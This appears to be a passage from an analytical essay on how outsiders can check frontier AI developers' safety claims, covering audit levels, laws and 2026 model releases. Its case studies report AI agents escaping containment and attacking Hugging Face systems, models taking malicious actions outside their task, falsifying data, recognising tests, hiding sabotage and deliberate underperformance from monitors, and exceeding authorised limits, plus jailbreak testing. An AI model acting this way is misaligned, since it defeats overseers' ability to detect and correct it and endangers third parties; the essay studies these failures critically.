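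A policy could link the scales by requiring a higher AAL for more dangerous models. Brundage and colleagues favor more assurance where errors would be more serious, but they do not assign an AAL to each tier. Matching the two would also be awkward, because a tier usually applies to one model in one area of risk, while an AAL applies to an audit that should cover the whole company.

### Proofs, and what lies outside them

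Strong assurance can also come from sources other than auditors. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers seek mathematical guarantees, using three parts: a world model, which describes how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines acceptable effects; and a verifier, which checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The paper gives a graded list for each part.

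- World models range from none at all, through a learned simulator whose workings nobody can inspect and models that human experts have audited, to models that someone has proved consistent with the laws of physics.
- Specifications range from none to a complete statement of everything people might want, which nobody knows how to write.
- Verifiers range from no measurable guarantee, through various kinds of testing, to formal proof.

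Suppose a developer proves that its filter never passes on an answer containing any of 10,000 listed DNA sequences, and a computer checks every step of the proof. This gives far stronger assurance than 300 blocked attacks, because the proof covers every possible input, including ones that no tester would think of.

But the proof covers only that claim. A dangerous sequence missing from the list can pass, and so can a listed one that the model writes as a riddle, because the specification doesn't cover either. If thieves copy the weights and run the model without the filter, the world model's assumption that every answer goes through the filter no longer holds. The proof is still valid in all three cases, just as the Windows certificate was good evidence that Windows met a weak set of requirements.

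The three grades therefore have to be read together. Even a perfect verifier can't make up for a specification that leaves out the main danger, and brief testing isn't enough to make a complete specification very useful. An AAL instead grades how far an outsider's conclusion can be trusted. Even with a flawless proof, auditors have to confirm that the company's servers are running the program the proof covers.

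The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has since funded Safeguarded AI, a research programme on this approach. For now, proofs are better suited to components with exact rules, such as access controls, than to broad claims such as "this model will not help anyone build a weapon".

### When Anthropic must let outsiders in

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy provides for two outside checks. The more demanding is the external review of a Risk Report, in which reviewers see the report with almost no redactions and judge its substance. They comment publicly on whether it contains enough information, how sound its reasoning is, where they disagree and how Anthropic could reduce the risk. They also assess whether Anthropic's redactions are reasonable.

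Anthropic's policy requires an external review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the report's public version is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated research. The public version is significantly redacted if the redactions prevent readers from meaningfully assessing whether they agree with the report's conclusions. Anthropic's own officers and governing bodies make that judgment. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at any time, but that review may be private.

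The first condition may be hard to apply now that Anthropic has declared the threshold met without naming a model that crossed it. The narrower rule probably applies, even though Anthropic appears to promise more in the policy's table of thresholds. There, it commits to publishing Risk Reports subject to external review at this threshold and doesn't mention redactions. But according to a footnote, that column only summarises commitments from elsewhere.

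The rules on choosing reviewers are fairly strict. A reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic, its reviewers must have no close personal relationships with anyone there, and it should not depend entirely on work for AI companies to survive. The Trust must approve the choice. The rules on timing are weaker. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally approved the report and decided whether to go ahead, so the review can embarrass the company but won't necessarily stop a release. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust see the report.

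The other check is a third-party review, about once a year, of whether Anthropic kept the policy's main procedural commitments. Anthropic says this review will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Reviewers might confirm that a Risk Report came out on time and that the right people approved it. They wouldn't have to check whether its conclusions were correct, or whether filters were switched off on the contractors' platforms.

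Anthropic has also sought reviews without being clearly obliged to, on varying terms. METR's October review, which Jurkovic and colleagues call "relatively lightweight", involved no tests of the models, so it does not meet even AAL-1. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments. Under the formal process, reviewers must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like.

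The November review of the section on automated research went deeper. METR received a private version of the Risk Report and extensive other non-public data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. METR's access went beyond AAL-1 in some respects, although an AAL-2 audit would cover the company's practices more broadly.

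ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reproduces a September post in which Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. That could bring the length and depth of access closer to AAL-3. But AAL-3 auditors can also examine any area of concern, and someone other than the company pays them.

### What the laws ask outsiders to check

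Legislators have mostly let developers choose their own capability thresholds. The laws differ more in how much evidence they require and whether anyone outside the company has to examine it.

The European Union's Code of Practice (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires the most evidence. Signatories define their own risk tiers, but they must test models rigorously and send the EU's AI Office the results and their reasons for accepting the remaining risk. Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for evaluators and found none. These checks therefore cover the substance of a developer's safety claims, though the second exception may matter a lot while qualified evaluators are scarce.

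California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely on disclosure. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups them with parts of the EU's AI Act as laws under which developers assess and disclose how they manage risks. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework that includes its thresholds, and must follow it. When it releases a model, it must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but it can lawfully report that they weren't involved at all. Brundage and colleagues find that the two state laws cover misuse and unintended behaviour only partially, while the Code covers them fully.

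Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls it the first state law to mandate independent audits of frontier developers. From 2028, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" and assesses its internal controls in detail. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

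The audit mainly tests whether the developer followed its own framework. The Act requires a framework to describe how the developer sets thresholds, reduces risks and reviews whether its safeguards are adequate, but doesn't set a minimum for any of these. A company that promises its filter will let through less than 1% of attacks would break that promise if 2% got through, while a company that promises "appropriate filters" may well pass even if 20% got through.

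Auditors can reach the substance in one way, because the section of the Act they audit also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. If a company claimed that its filter blocked nearly everything and the auditor found that it didn't, the auditor would have grounds to report this, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This again favours companies that make vague claims, since those are harder to show to be false.

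A legal audit may also examine a different document from the one the public knows. Anthropic says it uses separate documents to address legal requirements that differ from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Nathan Calvin, in a criticism listed by thezvi, says Anthropic's separate compliance framework is weaker than its policy and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. The Illinois law does require frameworks to cover risks from internal use, though the developer decides how to manage them.

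The penalties are small for companies of this size. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company that just meets the minimum revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Developers may worry more about the published audit report than the fine.

### The accord and the planned standards body

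In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and has no legal force. An auditor of internal controls usually checks whether a company's procedures work as the company intends, so the accord's audit seems to test adherence more than substance.

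Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a body that might set common standards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed the work that month, and that the body was modelled on the American self-regulator for brokers and investment firms. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reported that they had first wanted a federal role.

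The most detailed account of the proposed body's functions is 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. The body would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, specify how companies should carry out their voluntary safety commitments, and accredit auditors. The planners had not decided whether it should test models itself or how it would share that work with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

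If the body only checks whether the companies keep their existing promises, it will test adherence. But ETV Bharat reports that it would set practical benchmarks for those promises, which could add substance. A benchmark might specify how many attacks a filter must withstand before a company can claim to have "sufficiently minimized" a risk. Accrediting auditors could matter just as much. Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and hardly any exist for frontier AI, so the companies' own body may end up writing the standards that auditors use to judge the companies.

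Critics quoted by 李 worry that the body could become a barrier to competitors, especially developers of open models, who might have little say in its standards. Someone who had worked with an earlier industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, doubted that such organisations solve the problem, because companies and politicians sometimes create a new institution to respond to public concern. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination. According to ETV Bharat, the company thinks each developer should be responsible for the safety of its own products.

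| Check | Does an outsider test whether the developer kept its own rules? | Does an outsider test whether the safeguards are good enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's external review | Partly | Yes, but the policy requires it only in narrow circumstances |
| Anthropic's annual procedural review | Yes | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Partly, through the AI Office | Yes, through outside tests of the model, with exceptions |
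| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No audit; the state can enforce the law | No |
| Illinois' SB 315, from 2028 | Yes, every year | Only indirectly, through the ban on false statements |
| White House accord | Probably, through an external auditor | Unclear |
| Planned standards body | Probably | Possibly, if it sets demanding benchmarks or tests models |

### Cost, access and independence

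Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. A small developer might not be able to afford these audits, and even a large one would have to take some of its best engineers away from other work to answer auditors' questions. Cost is a weak objection for the companies that Illinois covers, since $1 million is at most 0.2% of their revenue. The shortage of auditors is more serious, because if the law creates demand for audits faster than auditors can learn the work, the result may be many cheap checks of paperwork. Starting with the few most advanced developers and automating routine tests would help.

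Developers also fear that auditors will leak trade secrets, or that spies will steal the weights through an auditor's laptop. Each additional person with access does increase the risk. Auditors can reduce it by working on the company's premises and on monitored devices, or by dividing the work so that nobody sees everything. But such protections can weaken an audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's Act, a developer may restrict note-taking and stop auditors from removing or keeping materials. An auditor who can't take notes will struggle to compare this year's test records with last year's, so the restrictions should apply only to the most sensitive files.

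The hardest problem is that the developer usually chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois forbids financial interests between the two and payments that depend on the audit's result. But a company can still hire a more agreeable auditor the next year, and auditors know this. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to have other sources of income at AAL-2, and someone other than the developer to pay them at AAL-3. A fund that all developers contribute to, with a regulator assigning the auditors, would remove most of an auditor's incentive to please the developer.

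The pool of experts is also small. 李 names Beth Barnes, METR's founder and chief executive, and Paul Christiano, a board member of OpenAI's foundation, among the possible scientific advisers to the planned standards body, although the planners had not yet approached everyone under consideration. Barnes also co-wrote METR's October review. This is not improper, and a standards body without such people would be worse. But if the same few experts advise the industry's body and audit its members, they may find it awkward to criticise either.

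Reviewers who depend on a company's cooperation can still disagree with it. In its November review, METR said Anthropic had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. The review came out five days before the company told investors that it had met the threshold. This doesn't show that METR would have been as frank about something that threatened a release. METR does state near the top of the review who could redact the text and what METR was free to disclose. An outside review without such a statement deserves less trust.

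## The five steps applied to releases of 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Each came with a rating that sounds alarming, Astra's for cyberattacks and Opus 5.5's for weapons. The five steps show how much we can learn about the safeguards from each rating and the evidence around it.

### How Astra got its ratings

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement. All three ratings describe what the model can do.

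A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI first applied the Critical rating as a precaution. On 7 August, it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities. On 1 September, after more tests, it announced that it believed Astra met the threshold.

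Some of the evidence for that finding is weak. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but it may have learned about those flaws in training. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and also used two previously unknown flaws.

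The most direct evidence comes from laboratory tests in which OpenAI's own security experts gave Astra widely used software to attack and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours. The experts then realised that their copy of the browser lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

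Outside tests confirm a large improvement, but not every part of the definition. The security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, against 34 for Sol. In Irregular's tests, Astra did not successfully attack any fully hardened target and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports that one successful browser attack was made with the browser's content sandbox disabled, so the flaw alone would not give an attacker full control of a browser with ordinary settings. The evidence that Astra can defeat hardened systems therefore comes mainly from OpenAI. This warrants some caution about the label, though OpenAI had accepted demanding duties by applying it.

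The High rating in biology is still precautionary. Astra passed OpenAI's marks on three of four tests, but it passed one of them only because OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers. On that test, Astra scored 63% without this rule and 90% with it, against a mark of 80%. The rule is sensible, because otherwise a model could look less capable just by refusing more often.

### What Critical required of OpenAI

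At Critical, OpenAI had to guard against people using Astra for attacks and against Astra taking unauthorised harmful actions, during development as well as after release.

For internal work, OpenAI encrypted stored copies of Astra, monitored all use of Astra with tools, and required the model to pass alignment tests before employees could use it. It paused work that did not meet these requirements. It had already paused some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident in July, then continued smaller projects under stricter controls. On 28 August, four days before it declared Astra Critical, it restarted a large training run for future versions.

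Neither the announcement nor the system card gives the date on which OpenAI specified adequate safeguards, so outsiders can't check whether it halted development until then, as the framework requires.

OpenAI also limited access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that a small group of testers would get them first, followed by vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It also reported that the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

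In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a demonstration attack under ordinary access and 92% under Daybreak Blue. The model has the same Critical rating under both kinds of access, but a stolen Daybreak Blue account would be far more useful to an attacker.

### Evidence that the safeguards stop misuse

Astra refused 91.5% of the prompts in OpenAI's test of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. The test covered the model alone, without the classifiers that screen requests and answers in the public product. AI attackers had written the prompts to defeat earlier models, which may make Astra's lead over Sol look larger than it otherwise would. However, half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training Astra.

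The figure is also a rate per prompt, not per attacker. Someone who made ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, would succeed at least once about 59% of the time, so the other layers of protection matter a great deal.

OpenAI also tested the layers together. Jailbreaks it already knew about no longer produced working attacks on ExploitBench, but searches for new ones found some that got the model to help with building attacks. OpenAI has added protections against these and is still testing those protections. It estimates that one part of the search used 200,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. That figure indicates considerable effort but doesn't measure how often attacks succeed.

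Four outside companies also tried to break the safeguards. Unlike ordinary users, they could see which layer had blocked an attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required it to unlock prohibited kinds of help while leaving the model able to do the work.

The system card doesn't give the four companies' names, the time they spent, or the number of attempts they made. If each company counts as one campaign, four failures in four campaigns give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 53% on the success rate of similar teams (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The companies' special access makes the result more reassuring than this calculation suggests. But real attackers may have more time, and only one team needs to succeed.

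SecureBio, an outside non-profit that studies biological risks, found that Astra with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. Astra allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99% for Sol. When SecureBio tested Sol, it noted that the answers it did not count as refusals varied substantially in risk. A reader therefore knows roughly how often the safeguards let through requests they should have refused in that test.

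### Evidence about Astra's own behaviour

OpenAI relies mainly on alignment to prevent Astra from causing harm on its own, with monitoring as a second layer. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, a monitor for serious misbehaviour flagged 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of Sol's. This is a good improvement, but if people gave Astra a little over twice as many tasks as they gave Sol, the expected number of serious cases would be the same.

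In a test inspired by the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI planted a forbidden target near a very difficult problem. Sol attacked the target in 55% of runs and Astra never did. In another test, Sol looked for a way around a warning or an access restriction in 64% of runs, compared with 19% for Astra.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, got a less favourable result. It gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulation where internet access appeared to be enabled by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, or 12%, Astra took malicious actions outside its task, such as trying to slip harmful code into software that others rely on. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500 runs. No real systems were at risk, because other AI models simulated every tool and system.

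In a post on 28 September, AISI reported that Astra carried out such attacks more often in simulations than previous OpenAI models. Simulations don't show how often the deployed product would do this, because its classifiers and monitors might stop many attempts. Testers sometimes switch these protections off. AISI disabled Sol's cyber classifiers for an exercise in July, and OpenAI said this was done to measure underlying capability.

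AISI's results are relevant to OpenAI's claim that Astra is better aligned than Sol, because that claim is about the model itself. The two organisations' results are consistent if Astra stays within clear boundaries more reliably than Sol but takes more liberties when they are vague. The fall from 60 runs to 2 fits this explanation.

Astra also often reasoned about whether its surroundings were simulated. If it attacked only because it had correctly concluded that they were, the test would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave outside a simulation. AISI warned that other developers' models had judged this incorrectly in earlier incidents, and it was running further experiments.

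Good results can be less convincing when a model is aware that it may be in a test. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, tested Astra for three days. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. But in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

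Monitoring has become harder too. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's does, and that Astra is better at controlling what it writes there. When OpenAI told Astra to sabotage a task secretly, a specialised monitor that saw both reasoning and actions caught nearly every case, but the production system sometimes failed to give the sabotage its highest priority, which alerts the security team.

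OpenAI also told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so deliberately. A monitor that read only Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to do this covertly.

This affects the capability ratings as well as the safeguards. A finding that a model is *below* a threshold assumes that the model performed as well as it could in the tests. OpenAI had to instruct Astra to underperform, so the experiment does not show that Astra deliberately underperformed in its real assessment. But the finding that Astra is below High in AI self-improvement now relies more on that assumption and less on OpenAI's ability to detect deliberate underperformance.

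The monitoring also has gaps. It does not apply to Astra in one of OpenAI's interfaces for programmers, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. In another, it can sometimes send an alert but can't pause the conversation automatically. Because the monitoring runs at the same time as the model, a harmful action may finish before the monitoring intervenes.

OpenAI updated the system card on 9 September to say that finding no failures in these tests does not establish reliability elsewhere. On 22 September it published results from revised alignment tests, in which Astra again left the planted target alone. A week later it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra. People who use these agents need to know whether the earlier tests resemble work that continues without a person watching.

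OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended the conclusion that all the safeguards together are good enough, and the company's leadership accepted it. The card includes no outside organisation's opinion on that question. The outside tests covered separate parts, and Apollo's three days of testing is well short of the weeks or months that even the lowest AI Assurance Level takes.

### Claude Opus 5.5

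In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic made two judgements about the model's ability and one about the risk that remains. It found that the model had reached the lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons but not the higher one, and that the risk from misalignment was "low".

Reaching the lower threshold triggers Anthropic's unconditional commitment to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. The finding on the higher threshold also matters for safety because, if the model could in fact replace a leading weapons specialist, it would need protections for a wider set of uses, and Anthropic would not have committed to provide them for this model.

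The "low" rating applies only to misalignment, so a headline calling Opus 5.5 "low-risk" would wrongly extend it to weapons. In August, Anthropic had separately assessed the weapons risk as "low but not negligible".

"Low" is also a less favourable rating than Anthropic had given Claude Opus 5, released in July. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, the company rated that model's alignment risk "very low", though higher than for models before Mythos Preview. The change in rating alone doesn't show whether the newer model behaved worse, the evidence was weaker, or the assessors had become more cautious.

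A rating may also depend on how another model was assessed. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic noted that the model was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had rated very low, and that it showed no new worrying alignment properties. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* describes a similar step for an earlier model. Anthropic wrote no new Risk Report for Opus 4.8 because it judged that the model did not advance capabilities beyond Mythos Preview.

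Such comparisons save work and are reasonable if the first assessment was sound. But three later ratings that rely on one earlier rating don't independently confirm it, and one mistake could make all four wrong. The critic of the Opus 4.8 card argued that Anthropic's reassurance sometimes went beyond its evidence, but did not claim that the model was unsafe. The critic objected, among other things, to tests that might not measure what they were meant to, models that recognise tests, and AI judges that are very similar to the model being assessed.

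The safeguards need their own evidence because one model can have several sets of them. Anthropic released its September flagship with two levels of safeguards, as Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and as Claude Mythos 5.1. A test of Fable's extra protections in biology and cybersecurity would provide little evidence about Mythos, even though the underlying model is the same.

Anthropic's success with its automated search for jailbreaks suggests that it is good at finding weaknesses in its chemical and biological filters generally, but doesn't show how often attacks on Opus 5.5 succeed. Its contractors' platforms went eleven months without these filters, which shows that protection depends on where the filters are switched on as well as how strong they are.

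METR, an outside reviewer, examined Anthropic's risk judgements in sections of the August Risk Report, which came out before Opus 5.5. Its reviews can support Anthropic's general reasoning about misalignment and automated research, but they do not confirm the "low" rating Anthropic gave Opus 5.5. METR also did not test the model's weapons abilities or its filters. Anthropic's November card for Claude Mythos 5.2 is newer evidence about a different model.

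### The two records

| Step | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| What the label describes | Ability: Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, below High in AI self-improvement | Ability: at the lower chemical and biological threshold, below the higher. Remaining risk: "low" for misalignment |
| How the developer assigned it | Cybersecurity: a precaution in August, a finding in September. Biology: a precaution | Anthropic's determinations in its system card |
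| What it obliges | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk in development and at release. Date on which OpenAI specified them: not published | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections |
| Evidence for the safeguards | Tests of refusals, jailbreaks, alignment and monitoring, with mixed results. Time and attempts by the four outside companies: not published | For Anthropic's filters in general: a company-assessed search for jailbreaks, and a past failure to keep filters on everywhere |
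| Who checked | Several outside organisations tested parts. OpenAI alone judged the whole sufficient | METR reviewed sections of an earlier Risk Report, not this model's safeguards |

### GPT-6.1 Astra, held back without a new tier

OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did poorly in alignment tests, not because of a new capability rating.

No one could have predicted from the tiers alone that GPT-6.1 Astra would be stopped. OpenAI had just released Astra at its highest cyber tier, "Critical", so that tier did not mean a model was too dangerous to release. A tier depends on what a model can do, whereas the tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra examined what it tends to do.

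The tier can still affect how much a bad tendency matters. Ignoring instructions may only waste the user's time if the model can't break into anything, but it is much more serious if the model can attack well-defended systems. OpenAI treats alignment as one of the safeguards against harmful cyber actions, so poor alignment results can make the safeguards inadequate even if the model's cyber ability hasn't changed.

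### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped the environment OpenAI had relied on to contain them and compromised Hugging Face systems. Astra was not involved. METR later investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

OpenAI says retrospective tests suggest that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, effective safeguards existed, but the evaluation ran without them. A statement about a model's public release gives no assurance about tests inside the company, where developers may deliberately remove protections to see what the model can do.

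The evaluation had relied on the assumption that containment would hold. A long record without escapes would have been weak support for that assumption if earlier models had never seriously tried to escape. Running 1,200 agents behind the same barrier also doesn't amount to 1,200 independent tests of it, since one weakness may let them all through. The assumption becomes less safe as models improve, so developers need to test it again with each stronger model before relying on it.

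Outside testers can make similar mistakes. In July AISI gave agents live internet access during a cyber exercise and told them which simulated networks they could attack. It later identified 19 events in which agents went beyond what it had intended to authorise, two of them involving Sol. The limits were written instructions and could not physically stop the agents from doing something else. AISI published an update on its security changes on 1 October.

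### What a headline could accurately claim

For Astra, a headline might read: "Independent tests prove Critical AI model can't be used for cyberattacks." The strongest sentence about its safeguards that the record supports is longer:

Four outside companies found no jailbreak of Astra's cyber safeguards that met OpenAI's criteria, but OpenAI found some in its own searches and added protections against them.

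For Claude Opus 5.5, the misleading version might be: "Anthropic's low-risk model is protected against weapons misuse." The record supports a narrower sentence:

Anthropic judges that Claude Opus 5.5 can significantly help people who have basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, and it has committed to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections for the model.
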